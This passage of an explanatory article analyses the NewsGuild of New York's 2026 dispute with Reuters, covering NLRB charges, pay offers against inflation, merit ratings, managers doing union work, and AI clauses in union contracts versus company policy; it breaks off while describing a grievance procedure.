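On 19 September 2025, the agency approved the union's request to withdraw the charge, according to the NLRB's *Reuters America LLC* (2025). The record does not include a reason. Talks began in the second half of that year, so the two sides may have agreed on the format between themselves.

The podcast producer in the May 2026 charge, Evan Jacoby, had discussed the parent company's Homeland Security contracts in a Teams chat with non-union colleagues. The chat led to an internal letter to executives, which Jacoby did not sign and which someone leaked to the media. According to the NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY takes legal action against Reuters* (2026), Reuters investigated whether Jacoby had helped to leak the letter and imposed no discipline, but within days of the investigation's end, a manager who had earlier said the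 company planned to hire Jacoby full-time reversed course. The NLRB's *Reuters America, LLC* (2026) lists allegations of discipline and retaliation.

The timing helps the union, because a sudden reversal after an investigation is common evidence of retaliation. Reuters could reply that a six-month contract had ended. It could also argue that the law protects employees who act together over their own working conditions, and that this protection doesn't cover a letter about the parent company's government customers. The union may have more difficulty with that legal question than with the factual dispute.

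According to TheWrap, a security guard took a union officer aside during the silent march in June and said the employees were violating company policy. The NLRB classifies the allegations as retaliation and coercive statements. Employees generally have more freedom to protest on a public sidewalk than in a room where colleagues are working, so the case may depend on how much the march disrupted the newsroom. In May 2026, the same union local settled a dispute with the magazine publisher Condé Nast over employees the company had fired or disciplined after a "march on the boss". The NewsGuild of New York's *Front Page Archives* presents the settlement as a vindication, but it sets no precedent for Reuters.

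The July charge accuses managers of taking over reporting and writing without first bargaining with the union. On 5 August the union filed another charge over the previous day's bargaining session. The NLRB lists it as refusal to bargain or bad-faith bargaining. Of all the charges, this one could matter most in a strike. Bad-faith bargaining would help explain why the members had no contract, so it would be easy to link to a strike. It could also prevent Reuters from lawfully declaring an impasse. But the NLRB judges good faith on an employer's conduct as a whole, and the union's public account does not describe what managers did at the session.

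### Why the union counts five, and who filed the other charges

The union counts five charges since bargaining began, which matches the five from 2026 and leaves out the July 2025 charge. The union has not explained its count. It may have excluded the earlier charge because it withdrew it, or because the talks began after that charge, according to the NewsGuild of New York.

Two more charges date from 18 June 2026, and the union filed neither. One, case 02-CB-389673, is against the union. The NLRB's *The NewsGuild of New York (Thomson Reuters/Reuters America LLC)* (2026) lists an unnamed individual as the charging party and Reuters only as the employer involved. The charge alleges that the union broke its duty of fair representation, which requires a union to treat everyone in the unit without discrimination, bad faith or arbitrary decisions. The docket gives no details of the alleged conduct,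 and the case is open.

A union can violate the same section, 8(b)(1)(A), in several ways. In April 2026 the Board ruled against a longshoremen's local in Delaware that had refused for months to refer one of its members for work, according to an NLRB (2026) summary. The Reuters case may involve something much less serious.

The other charge from that day, in the NLRB's *Thomson Reuters/Reuters America LLC* (2026), is an individual's claim that Reuters retaliated for protected activity. The shared date and the unusual form of the company's name suggest that the same person filed both charges. An employee might do this if they believed that their employer had acted illegally and their union had failed to help, but the NLRB does not identify who filed either charge.

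### How much weight the charges deserve

Reuters could make a good case that the charges are weak evidence of wrongdoing. Charges are easy to file, and more than half are withdrawn or dismissed, according to the NLRB's *Unfair Labor Practice Charges Filed Each Year*. The NLRB's *GC Memorandum 24-03* reports that regional offices found merit in 41% of charges in fiscal 2023. No judge has ruled on any of the five current charges, so all of them remain unproven.

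Older cases against Reuters also ended without a finding. The union filed a charge over discipline and working conditions in March 2017, and the NLRB dismissed it in May 2026 (NLRB, *Reuters America LLC*, 2017). In March 2026, the agency dismissed a September 2018 charge about contract changes (NLRB, *Reuters America, LLC*, 2018).

The company could also point to the timing of the charges. In 2022 the Guild filed a bad-faith bargaining charge on the Monday of the week it struck, Poynter reported. The same local filed one against ProPublica two days before the April 2026 walkout there, according to TheWrap. This timing and the advice in Labor Notes make it reasonable to suspect that unions file some charges partly to protect strikers.

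The union can reply that a tactical motive does not make an accusation false. National dismissal rates include charges from individuals without lawyers, but the Guild has a law firm and a reason to protect its credibility with the regional office. The two old dismissals are weak evidence too, because the agency had put both cases on hold in favor of the contract's grievance procedure. In 2011, the two sides expected the government to issue a complaint against Reuters, which suggests that at least one earlier accusation had persuaded investigators. Most of the 2026 charges were also filed soon after a specific event.

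Reuters has its best argument in the dispute over the flyers. Bascobert, the company's president, might reasonably feel threatened by a protest near home and the photograph with the address. In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, on a Manhattan street, and many companies then increased security for their executives. An employer that learns its staff have published an executive's address has good reason to ask how it happened, even if nobody meant harm.

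The Guild says the leafleting was an ordinary labor protest. According to Roush, members used the flyers to compare Bascobert's pay, which they put at $10 million over three years, with the company's wage offer, and included a link to a petition. None of the union's written posts mentioned the address, and the union says it removed the photographs voluntarily. Staff at The New Yorker had previously picketed the house of Anna Wintour, a senior executive at its publisher, according to The NewsGuild's *Reuters journalists walk off the job, demand better pay*. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), the Supreme Court overturned an order barring a Chicago group from leafleting the suburb where a real estate broker lived. The ruling restrains courts rather than private employers, but it shows that leafleting near someone's home can be lawful.

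The 10 August charge, which the NLRB classifies under coercive statements, may therefore depend on what managers asked at the "investigatory meetings". Neither side has published the questions. Asking who took and posted the photograph would fit the company's concern for safety. If managers also asked who had organized the leafleting or what the union planned next, the meetings would look more like the questioning at Starbucks.

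## Pay: guaranteed raises, merit pay and inflation

A nominal wage is the amount an employer pays, and a real wage is what that amount can buy. If a salary rises by 2% in a year when prices rise by 4%, the real wage falls by about 2%. A general raise is a percentage increase that the contract guarantees to everyone in the bargaining unit. A merit pool is a share of payroll that managers distribute as raises according to performance ratings, so one employee may get several times the average raise and another nothing.

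### The offers in this round

In February 2026 management was offering a general raise of 0.5% and a merit pool of 1.5% of payroll, according to the journalists whose video The Baron reported on. By about May it had increased the general raise to 1%, plus merit raises, according to *Tell Reuters Execs*, an appeal by NYC CLC, New York City's central federation of unions. The appeal does not give the size of the merit pool.

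The NewsGuild described management's proposal in November without giving a percentage, so 1% is the latest public figure. Reuters may have improved on it since. The union has not published its own demand in this round. Outsiders therefore can't measure the gap between the two sides or judge whether a reasonable employer would accept the union's demand.

### What the offer would do to a $100,000 salary

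A new salary's value in last year's prices is the salary divided by one plus the inflation rate. At 4% inflation, a salary of $102,000 is worth $102,000 ÷ 1.04, or about $98,080, so someone who earned $100,000 the year before has lost about $1,920 in buying power. The table applies this calculation to the February offer, treating it as a yearly raise. It uses the 2.7% inflation rate that the journalists cited in February and the rate of about 4% that the union cited in November.

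| Employee | New salary | Real change at 2.7% inflation | Real change at 4% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the average merit raise | $102,000 | −$680 | −$1,920 |
| Receives no merit raise | $100,500 | −$2,140 | −$3,370 |

The largest of these losses equals almost nine days' pay. With the later general raise of 1%, and assuming the merit pool stayed at 1.5%, the average employee would lose about $190 at 2.7% inflation and $1,440 at 4%. Someone without a merit raise would lose $1,660 at the lower rate and $2,880 at the higher one.

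Both inflation rates are fairly close to official data. Prices rose 2.7% in the 12 months to November 2025, according to government figures quoted in Wichita Liberty's *Consumer Price Index for November 2025* (2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) shows that the rate fell to 2.4% for January and February 2026. At 2.4% inflation, the average employee would still have lost about $390.

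The November figure is harder to check because the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not publish a 12-month rate for October 2026. A government shutdown had stopped it from collecting prices in October 2025. The September rate was 3.7%, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026). The Wall Street Journal estimated 4% for October, as the activist outlet Fight Back! News reported in *Inflation higher than predicted in October* (2026). The bureau's index rose 3.8% in the nine months from January to October, so the union's "nears 4%" is fair.

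### How a fixed pool divides the staff

Suppose a desk has ten reporters who each earn $100,000. A merit pool of 1.5% gives their manager $15,000 to distribute, an average of $1,500 each. If the manager gives the two best reporters $3,500 each, the other eight get $1,000 each. With the 0.5% general raise, the two best reporters get 4% in total and just keep up with 4% inflation. The other eight get 1.5% and lose about 2.4% of their buying power. The pool does not grow even if all ten do outstanding work the next year.

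One journalist in the February video called this Reuters' version of the Hunger Games, the novels in which teenagers fight to the death. A general raise does not create this rivalry, because one employee's 3% does not reduce anyone else's raise.

The size of the merit pool also limits how many people can keep up with inflation. At 4% inflation, an employee with a 0.5% general raise needs another 3.5% from the pool. If everyone earns the same, a 1.5% pool can cover that for at most 43% of the staff, and only if the rest get no merit raise. With a 1% general raise, the limit is 50%. If a manager divided the pool equally, everyone's total raise would be below inflation.

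### Whether the offer is a pay cut

The union calls management's proposal "a pay cut disguised as a raise". It says inflation is close to 4% and that the general raise and merit pool together come to less than actual and forecast inflation over the whole contract. It also objects that managers would divide the merit pool unfairly.

The February offer came to 2% of payroll, well below inflation. The union's claim that the offer is below inflation is less certain for the current offer, because the union has not published that offer's size. If the general raise is still 1% and inflation is 4%, the claim is true as long as the merit pool is below 3% of payroll, twice its size in February.

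Even then, the offer would not cut everyone's real pay, since employees with the highest ratings could receive raises above inflation. The flyers that members distributed in July described an effective pay cut for "most members", according to Roush. That wording is more accurate than the November wording.

The claim about the whole contract depends on a forecast, and the union does not identify the one it used. Suppose the contract lasts three years, like the last one, and prices rise 4% in the first year. If the average employee's raise is 2% a year, inflation would have to fall to about 1% in each of the next two years for the employee to break even. With raises of 2.5% a year, it would have to fall to about 1.8%. Inflation could fall that far, since much of the recent increase in prices came from energy. Gasoline cost 37% more in October 2026 than a year earlier, and in June overall consumer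 prices fell 0.4% when energy became cheaper. But two years of inflation below 2% would be unusually favorable to Reuters' case.

A contract can avoid this guesswork by linking raises to the consumer price index, as many union contracts do, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This would protect the staff if prices rose faster than expected, but the company would no longer know its wage bill in advance. Neither side has said publicly that it proposed such a link.

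Reuters could reply that a small raise is better than none. An employee whose $100,000 salary stays frozen during a year of 4% inflation loses $3,850 in buying power, more than anyone would lose under the offer. That gives an individual a reason to want a deal soon, but it doesn't make the offer good. The company could also say that it competes with other employers' wages, which have not kept up with prices either. American wages rose 3.1% over the year to October, according to Fight Back! News. This only partly helps Reuters, because 3.1% is still more than the 2% it offered in February.

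The staff's loss is larger over five years. Prices rose 22% in the five years to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026). Guaranteed raises in those years, including the small guaranteed merit raises, compounded to about 11%. Someone who received only these raises has lost about 9% of their buying power, not counting the one-time $5,000 payment in the last contract. To keep up with prices, they would have needed about another 10% in merit raises.

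Most of this loss arose between contracts. Prices rose roughly 8% between October 2021 and the first raise under the last contract, and have risen almost 4% since January 2026. While the contract was in force, from 2023 to 2025, prices rose about 9%, slightly less than guaranteed pay. A long delay between contracts can therefore cost staff as much as small raises do.

### The rating system

Merit pay depends on performance ratings. The union says Reuters' ratings have little to do with actual performance and follow a bell curve, with most people in the middle and few at either end. Ratings can form that shape naturally if most staff do average work. The complaint is more serious if Reuters uses a forced distribution, in which an employer decides in advance how many people may receive each rating. A manager with six excellent reporters and room for two top ratings would then have to mark four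 of them down.

The union has not published the ratings, and neither it nor Reuters has said publicly whether the company sets formal quotas. Informal pressure could produce much the same result, because a manager who rates everyone as outstanding still has only 1.5% of payroll to give them. If every desk had almost the same share of high and low ratings each year for several years, regardless of what its staff had done, the ratings would probably come from a quota.

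The dispute over ratings dates back to at least November 2013, when the union told members that they had to take part in the annual appraisal to be eligible for a discretionary raise, but should "proceed with caution", according to The Baron's *Give yourself a rave review, union advises TR staff* (2013). The union accused management of using the label "poor performers" to push journalists out, whether or not the facts supported it. If managers insisted on a self-assessment, it advised members to write themselves a rave review. That advice is sensible if a bad rating can lead to someone losing their job, but it makes the appraisals less useful for deciding who deserves a raise.

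The company defended the system in an internal email that the New York Daily News obtained, probably in 2017. According to Talking Biz News, the company said merit raises let it reward exceptional performance and had brought "inflation-beating annual pay increases to most Guild employees" over six years. It also said it had explained to the union how it decided on the raises and had shown the union three years of past awards.

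This is Reuters' most detailed known defense of merit pay, and it may well have been accurate. But inflation was below 2% in every year from 2013 to 2016, so a much smaller raise could beat it. With inflation at 4%, the same pool would leave most people behind. If Reuters still gives the union these records, the union could use them to support its claim about the bell curve. Publishing them without names would make the claim more persuasive.

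### The case for merit pay and the case against it

A general raise gives the same percentage increase to a reporter whom Bloomberg is trying to hire and to one who would stay anyway. A merit pool lets Reuters spend more on the people it most fears losing. It also rewards effort and fixes the total cost in advance, however many people do well. But a general raise of the same total size would control costs just as well, so budget control is mainly an argument for keeping the total small.

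There is good evidence that pay for performance can work. The economist Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) studied an American company that began paying its windshield installers per windshield instead of by the hour. Output per worker rose 44%. About half of the increase came from the incentive's effect on effort, and much of the rest came from attracting and keeping more productive installers.

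An installer's output is much easier to count than a journalist's. A reporter may spend two months on an investigation that produces no story, and a copy editor's most valuable work may be removing an error before readers see it. Counting stories would reward short, easy ones. Newsrooms therefore rely on managers' opinions, and managers also decide who gets the assignments that lead to a good rating. The union says some Reuters managers compete with their staff for stories. If so, those managers may be rating people they compete with.

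A dispute over performance ratings at The New York Times shows how hard it is to tell whether such opinions are fair. In the NewsGuild of New York's *Racial Disparities in Performance Evaluations at The New York Times*, journalists at the paper analyzed company data and found that in 2021 being Hispanic reduced the odds of a high score by about 60%, and being Black by nearly 50%. According to The Wall Street Journal's *New York Times Union Finds Racial Disparities in Performance Reviews* (2022), the Times told the union that a consultant, hired after an earlier union analysis, had found minimal and inconsistent disparities and no systemic problem. Both analyses came from interested parties, and neither covers Reuters. But the Times staff could at least test the ratings, because they had the data.

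Forced distribution addresses a different problem, managers who avoid difficult conversations by giving almost everyone a high rating. The U.S. government's personnel office, OPM, has told agencies to give no more than 30% of their senior executives the top ratings, starting with reviews for the 2026 fiscal year. OPM argues that Congress meant the ratings to recognize outstanding work and help people improve poor work, and that they do neither when nearly everyone is rated outstanding.

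In a laboratory experiment, Johannes Berger, Christine Harbring and Dirk Sliwka (2013) found that people produced about 6% to 12% more when supervisors had to spread out their ratings. But this forced distribution made performance worse when participants could easily sabotage each other. Few journalists would sabotage a colleague's story, but one could easily withhold a tip or a source's phone number. This is a particular risk at a news agency, where reporters in Washington and Houston may each have half of the same story. Microsoft abandoned forced ranking in 2013, after complaints that it set colleagues against each other.

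On balance, the evidence supports some merit pay at Reuters, but not merit raises three times the size of the general raise, as the February offer proposed. When prices rise quickly, most staff need their merit raise just to keep up, so a raise meant to reward exceptional work instead determines whose pay falls behind inflation.

### What Reuters offered and agreed to before

In each of the last three rounds, Reuters ended up guaranteeing more than it had offered.

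| Contract agreed | Earlier company offer | Minimum yearly raises agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Most or all raises at its discretion | 1.5%, 1.5%, 1.5% |
| 2017 | 0% at first, later 1% to 1.5% | 2.25%, 2%, 2% |
| 2022 | 1% a year | 4%, 3%, 3%, plus small minimum merit raises |
| None yet (2026) | 0.5% in February, 1% by about May | |

The 2011 contract ended a two-and-a-half-year dispute during which the company had imposed its own work rules. Members ratified it 252 to 68, according to Poynter's *Members of the Newspaper Guild of New York ratify three-year contract* (2011). Reuters also agreed to pay the staff $7.6 million in lump sums, partly to settle labor board charges and partly in exchange for changes to work rules. The payments came to about $17,000 per person over three years, so looking only at percentage raises can miss much of a settlement's value.

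In 2017 the two sides blurred the distinction between general and merit raises. The NewsGuild of New York described the increases for the second and third years as a 2% general raise, but The Baron reported that only part of the guaranteed minimum came from a general raise. The March 2020 raise supports The Baron's version, because it combined a 1% general raise with a guaranteed 1% merit increase, according to Poynter. A guaranteed increase hardly depends on merit, but it let management keep its merit-pay system while everyone received at least 2%. The 2022 contract included a smaller guarantee of this kind, and another would be an obvious compromise in 2026.

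The 2022 round began with the two sides much further apart. The union asked for raises of 8%, 7% and 6%, while the company offered 1% a year and no back pay. The South China Morning Post reported that inflation was then about 9%, so someone who received only the guaranteed 1% would have lost more than 7% of their buying power in a year. At 4% inflation, the same raise means a loss of just under 3%.

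The general raises in the final contract, as the NewsGuild of New York listed them, were about two-fifths of the way from the company's offer to the union's demand. The $5,000 bonus helped lower-paid staff most proportionally, since it was worth more than 8% of a $60,000 salary but 5% of a $100,000 one. Unlike a raise, it did not increase salaries in later years.

This history suggests that 1% is unlikely to be Reuters' final offer. It is a weaker guide to how high the company will go, because inflation was much higher in 2022 than it is now.

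### Pay at other newsrooms

The highest figure among the same local's recent contracts is at ProPublica, where staff won raises of up to 24% over the life of their first contract, according to the NewsGuild of New York. Some staff will get less, and the annual rate depends on the contract's length. A 24% raise is about 7.4% a year over three years, or about 4.4% over five. First contracts can include large raises for people whose pay had fallen far behind their colleagues', so ProPublica is a weak guide to what everyone at Reuters could expect.

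Fortune's staff won raises totaling 11% in February 2026. The Forbes union emphasized a new minimum salary of $68,500, and the contracts at Time and Sports Illustrated also raised salary minimums. A higher minimum can substantially raise a junior employee's pay but does nothing for a reporter who already earns $100,000.

Larger news companies are a closer match. Dow Jones, whose newswires compete with Reuters for financial customers, agreed to raises totaling at least 8% over two years, or about 4% a year, in its *Memorandum of Agreement* with IAPE (2024). The New York Times agreed to an overall increase of 18.4%, according to Reuters' *New York Times union reaches tentative deal with the newspaper* (2023), in a contract that ran for five years, according to The NewsGuild's *New York Times Guild wins groundbreaking contract agreement*. Five months earlier, Reuters staff had won 10.5% over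 three years. Both contracts come to roughly 3.5% a year.

Total raises of 2% or 2.5% a year would therefore be low for a large American news organization. Reuters could fairly object that the Dow Jones and Times contracts made up for the high inflation of 2021 and 2022, and that unions publicize their best results. With inflation close to 4% again, the first objection is weaker than it was a year ago.

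### Profits and the president's pay

The union also argues that Reuters can afford more. In 2022 the NewsGuild of New York said that Thomson Reuters had taken in about $6.3 billion in cash from its operations since the end of 2017 and raised its dividend by nearly 29%. It added that the Thomson family, the majority owner, had grown more than $17 billion richer since the staff's last general raise. In the 2026 flyers, the union made a similar argument, citing Bascobert's $10 million over three years.

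If the 300 people in the unit earned an average of $100,000, a round number chosen for illustration, payroll would be $30 million a year. Giving everyone raises of 4% a year instead of 2% would cost about $3.7 million more over three years, before payroll taxes and benefits. That is a little over a third of what the union says Bascobert received, and a tiny fraction of the parent company's revenue.

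So Thomson Reuters could very probably afford to match inflation. That doesn't settle what it ought to pay, since a company can usually afford to pay more for many things, and the journalists bring in only a small part of Thomson Reuters' income. Bascobert runs a worldwide business, and the board would say it has to pay what other companies pay such executives. The board might also expect a generous American deal to prompt similar demands from Reuters staff elsewhere.

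Reuters has a legal reason to avoid arguing about affordability. In *NLRB v. Truitt Manufacturing* (1956), the Supreme Court held that an employer that says it cannot afford a raise may have to show the union financial evidence. Figures about Reuters' wealth would be relevant to a claim that it cannot pay, but the company has not publicly made that claim.

The president's pay is more useful to the union as an argument about fairness. If Reuters has to pay the market rate to keep its president, the same reasoning applies to an experienced energy correspondent whom a competitor might hire. Management could answer that merit raises serve this purpose, but with a pool of 1.5% of payroll, it can offer that correspondent little without leaving less for the rest of the desk.

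## Managers doing union members' work

Unit work is work that a contract or established practice assigns to members of the bargaining unit. At Reuters it includes reporting, writing, copy editing and photography. Unions try to limit who else may do it because a contract protects only the people it covers. If Reuters could give any story to a manager, it could comply with the contract while employing fewer and fewer people under it.

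Suppose 40 managers each spend half their week reporting, together doing the work of 20 full-time reporters. If Reuters therefore hires 20 fewer reporters, the union has 20 fewer members to pay dues, vote and strike. In an earlier dispute, the union argued that it bargains less effectively as more of its work goes to people outside the Guild, according to The Baron's *US union in demarcation dispute over role of Reuters editors* (2015).

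### The charge of July 2026

When the NewsGuild of New York announced its July charge that Reuters gave union work to managers without bargaining, it said top editors, including editor-in-chief Galloni, picked the best stories for themselves and spent time reporting and writing when they should have been managing. It also said managers persistently took the primary byline, or lead credit, over union members.

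If the union's count of more than 250 byline violations begins in January 2025, it comes to about three a week. That is probably a small share of the stories 300 people produce, but the violations could still matter a good deal to the reporters involved, because bylines are their record when they apply for another job. The union has not published the list, so outsiders can't tell whether a few managers are responsible or many.

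The union's announcements do not quote the byline rule, but the complaint implies that a union member's name should normally come before a manager's. Other newsroom unions also treat credit as a working condition. In 2025 IAPE, the union at The Wall Street Journal, filed a charge accusing the paper's publisher of restricting bylines and eliminating taglines (credits at the end of a story) without bargaining.

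A union would normally take a breach of a byline rule to an arbitrator, but arbitration is usually unavailable for new disputes once a contract expires. In November 2010, however, a federal appeals court held that Reuters had to arbitrate two disputes with the Guild, although their contract had expired more than a year and a half earlier, as Hornbeck (2010) reported in *2nd Circ. Says Arbitration Allowed In Reuters-Guild Suit*. The court relied on the arbitration clause in that contract, so the ruling helps the union now only if later contracts kept similar wording.

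### What the contract has allowed

The NewsGuild of New York's *When Is a Contract Not a Commitment?*, written about three years into the talks that ended in 2017, quotes the work-assignment clause in the 2011 contract: "Each Editor-in-Charge (EIC) and Assistant Picture Editor may perform bargaining unit work". A side letter gave the same right to the picture editor and to the bureau chiefs in New York, Chicago, Los Angeles and Washington. The union reads this list as barring all other managers from that work, which would mean that the Detroit bureau chief, for example, could not write a story.

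The union filed grievances over the bureau chiefs in Detroit and Boston, and over managing editor Paul Ingrassia's reporting on the auto industry. It also objected when Steve Adler, then editor-in-chief, took part in interviews with Donald Trump and the presidents of Iran and Turkey and shared the bylines.

A clause based on job titles is weak because the company assigns the titles. The union said Reuters had "conveniently and recently" made the Boston bureau chief an editor-in-charge. In June 2014, management identified 56 editors-in-charge it considered eligible to do unit work, about twice as many as when members ratified the contract in July 2011. The union proposed limiting their number and asked an arbitrator to rule on unit work by managers above that rank.

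The union's 2026 statements do not quote the clause as it appeared in the contract that expired in 2025. Some limit has probably survived, since management would otherwise have little reason to ask to remove it.

### Who counts as a supervisor

Section 2(11) of the National Labor Relations Act lists 12 supervisory powers. Having any one of them makes someone a supervisor if they use it with independent judgment, whatever their job title. In *NLRB v. Kentucky River Community Care* (2001), the Supreme Court confirmed that whoever claims a person is a supervisor must prove it. At Reuters, that would usually be the company.

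The share of their shifts that managers spend on union members' work is limited evidence that they are misclassified, though the union's complaint emphasizes it. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), a case about hospital nurses, the labor board said that people who split their time between supervising and ordinary work count as supervisors if they supervise for a regular and substantial part of it, and noted that 10% to 15% had been enough in earlier cases. A Reuters editor who reports four days a week and spends the fifth assigning and disciplining staff might therefore qualify as a supervisor, while one who reports all week and can only suggest stories for someone else to assign probably would not.

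The union's complaints about misclassification and lost work also call for different remedies. A manager without real authority belongs in the unit and could keep reporting under a union contract. A genuine supervisor stays outside the unit, and the union wants that person to do less reporting.

### When moving work requires bargaining

In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer had to bargain before replacing its unionized maintenance staff with a contractor's employees doing the same work. A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning in *Regal Cinemas v. NLRB* (2003), after a theater chain gave its projectionists' work to managers without bargaining.

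An employer can break the law by moving union work to just one person outside the bargaining unit. In *Ampersand Publishing, LLC d/b/a Santa Barbara News-Press and Graphics Communications Conference* (2026), the NLRB found that a California newspaper had violated its duty to bargain by, among other things, doing this in about June 2011. The Board ordered the newspaper to reverse the transfer if the union asked, and to compensate employees for any losses. But the newspaper had broken a settlement and did not contest the case, so the Board accepted the allegations as true. The order came more than 14 years after the transfer, and the owner had filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

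To win its July charge, the Guild would have to show that Reuters changed something. Reuters could answer that its managers have reported and written for well over a decade, and could cite the union's own complaints as proof. The union could reply that it never accepted the practice and filed grievances against it. Its case would be stronger if it could show that managers now do more of this work than they did under the last contract. The six-month limit on charges is another obstacle, because a charge filed on 20 July 2026 covers only events since about 20 January. The Guild could cite byline violations from 2025 as background, but probably not as part of the charge itself.

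A new clause allowing managers to do the work would largely end this legal argument, because the union would have agreed to the practice in advance. Reuters might also be able to impose the clause without the union's agreement if the talks reached a genuine impasse. In *Antelope Valley Press* (1993), another newspaper case, the Board held that an employer may insist on the right to give unit work to people outside the unit, as long as it neither insists on redefining the unit nor stops the union from arguing that those people belong in it.

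### The proposal and the case for it

The NewsGuild says Reuters wants managers to have "free rein to spend all their time doing Guild work". It calls such managers MINOs, or "managers in name only". TheWrap says, more mildly, that the proposal would let supervisors do work now assigned to union-represented journalists. Reuters has not publicly given its own account, so the claim that managers could report full-time comes only from the union.

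Management also tried to broaden the clause in the talks that ended in 2017, when its negotiator was Jonathan Leff, a former global commodities editor. According to the union, Leff argued that editors should "lead from the front" and that editors-in-charge and senior editors were often the most exceptional journalists on their beats.

There are good editorial reasons to let managers keep reporting. An energy editor who still talks to traders is better able to notice when a reporter's story is wrong. If promotion meant giving up reporting, some of the best reporters would refuse it, and those who accepted would gradually lose their sources. A rigid rule against managers reporting can also waste time in a small bureau, where the manager may be the only person free to attend a press conference.

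The union replied in 2015 that managers put their own copy ahead of their reporters' stories in the queue. It later said reporters had complained of delays while their editors researched and wrote. Reporters are also at a disadvantage when they compete with the person who assigns the stories.

These objections become stronger the more a manager writes, so the editorial case supports letting managers report occasionally but does little to justify letting them report full-time. Someone who reports full-time doesn't need to be a manager. Reuters' contract in Canada, the Canadian Media Guild's *Collective Agreement (Ontario)* (2026), has a senior reporter grade for such people. Since April 2026, senior reporters there have earned at least C$2,549.70 a week, almost 7% more than the top of the ordinary reporters' scale, and they remain in the bargaining unit. The contract excludes the news editor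 and deputy news editors from the unit by title.

A compromise might limit how much unit work people outside the unit can do. The News Media Guild's (2025) contract with the Guardian in the US caps staff on secondment who do unit work at 30% of journalist roles and bars the company from using them to make layoffs possible. Disputes over job titles go to arbitration. At Reuters, a cap on the number of managers who may report would be fairly easy to check from bylines, but a cap on their hours would be much harder because bylines don't show time spent rewriting.

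### Where the line is hard to draw

Rewriting a reporter's weak draft is part of an editor's job. But copy editors belong to the Reuters unit, so editing is also unit work, and managers could not do their jobs if they were banned from it. A workable rule could allow a manager to correct or restructure a story that a union member has reported, and leave the byline with the reporter. It would need to treat the manager differently if rewriting filled a whole shift that a copy editor used to work.

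A source such as a president may agree to an interview only if the editor-in-chief attends. Reuters should not have to turn that down, but the editor does not have to write the story. When Adler and two other managers joined the reporter Dave McKinney to interview Rahm Emanuel, then mayor of Chicago, they left the byline to McKinney, and the union praised them for it. This arrangement keeps the access with almost no downside for the company. It works less well for a confidential source who will speak only to one editor.

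During breaking news, a manager who sees a central bank's decision first should send the headline. Waiting for a union member would hurt customers without protecting anyone's job. But urgent news is routine at a news agency, so an exception for emergencies could cover much of the work the rule reserves for union members. If Reuters scheduled only a manager overnight, every story on that shift would count as an emergency. The exception would be safer for the union if it ended once a union member could take over and did not cover staffing gaps caused by the company's own scheduling.

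Software makes it unclear what counts as unit work. Suppose a reporter used to write short stories about company results, and Reuters now has a program draft them while a manager checks and publishes each one. Neither the manager nor a union member has written the stories. If the contract defines unit work as reporting and writing, Reuters could say the manager is only supervising the output. If it defines unit work as producing news stories, the checking has replaced the reporter's task and should stay in the unit.

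Several unions at the newspaper chain McClatchy have filed grievances over an AI tool, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. They allege that the company broke contract rules requiring advance notice of major technological changes. A notice rule would not prevent managers from taking over the checking, so it can't replace a clear definition of unit work. At a nonunion McClatchy paper in Pennsylvania, stories made with the tool disclose AI assistance and credit a named journalist for the reporting, so a reporter can keep the credit while doing less of the work.

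### Managers as substitutes in a strike

Reuters may use managers to cover for strikers regardless of what the contract allowed before the strike, but the work-assignment clause affects how many managers have recent reporting experience and current sources.

The 2014 figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the unit's work managers could cover. The 56 editors-in-charge were equal to 21% of the reporters, editors and photographers in the unit, which implies about 270 journalists. If each manager had worked 60 hours a week instead of 40 and done only unit work, they could have replaced about 84 people, or nearly a third. The real figure would have been lower because they also had to run the news service. But Reuters would not need to replace all of the unit's work, since it could assign managers to the interest-rate decisions and company results that financial customers need most, and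 drop features.

The dispute over misclassification could affect this plan. Federal law does not protect supervisors who strike, so Reuters could fire one who refused to cover for the staff. But a "manager in name only" who is legally an employee could join the strike with the same protection as a reporter. Few are likely to do so, because they would risk their jobs on a ruling about their status that might come years later.

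## AI rules in company policy and AI rules in a union contract

The New York Times bars its newsroom from using generative AI without human guidance and review. Its journalists' union wants a similar rule in their contract, and management has resisted, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). The two sides largely agree that people should supervise the software, but disagree about whether management may change the rule on its own. Reuters also has an AI policy, and its journalists could agree with all of it and still want the rules in their contract.

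An employer writes its own policies and can usually rewrite them, while a contract clause binds both sides until the contract ends. Under the 2024 contract between the political news company Politico and the Washington-Baltimore News Guild, for example, Politico may adopt or drop a workplace policy 20 business days after telling the union. It must bargain over revisions to employee handbook policies if the union asks, but it can impose its own version if the talks fail. Changing the contract itself requires a written agreement signed by both sides.

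The NLRB can enforce that last rule. In a 2026 case, it ruled that three Texas orchestras, which it treated as one employer, broke the law by changing contract provisions on wages and emergencies mid-contract. The union had no duty even to bargain over the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Relations/Refusal to Bargain (N.L.R.B.)* (2026).

Signing a contract also usually means giving up the right to strike until it expires. Politico's staff gave it up for three years, and both sides agreed that neither had to bargain again over working conditions during that time, apart from exceptions written into the contract. If Reuters journalists accepted similar terms and left AI to company policy, they would have no clause to enforce if Reuters weakened that policy during the contract, and they could not strike over the change without breaking it. So even a journalist who is content with today's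 policy may have a reason to strike now.

Unions also doubt that assurances will last. In 2024 Ziff Davis, the publisher of PCMag and Mashable, told its union that it had no plans for new AI tools but insisted on remaining free to introduce them. The union summarized this position as "Just Trust Us" (CWA, *Ziff Davis Creators Guild (ZDCG) 2024 Contract Negotiations on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That May, a news report revealed that AdVon, a company behind AI-written articles with fake bylines, had once listed Ziff Davis as a client on its website. The listing made the assurance harder to believe, though it does not prove that Ziff Davis published such articles. In July, 92% of the unit pledged to strike on Amazon Prime Day, an important day for the company's revenue, and Ziff Davis agreed to an AI clause.

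### How a grievance reaches an arbitrator

A grievance is a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract. Most American union contracts send unresolved grievances to an arbitrator, a private judge whom the two sides choose and pay together. Suppose a Politico reporter discovers that software has published a summary that nobody checked. Under Politico's contract, the complaint would go through three steps:

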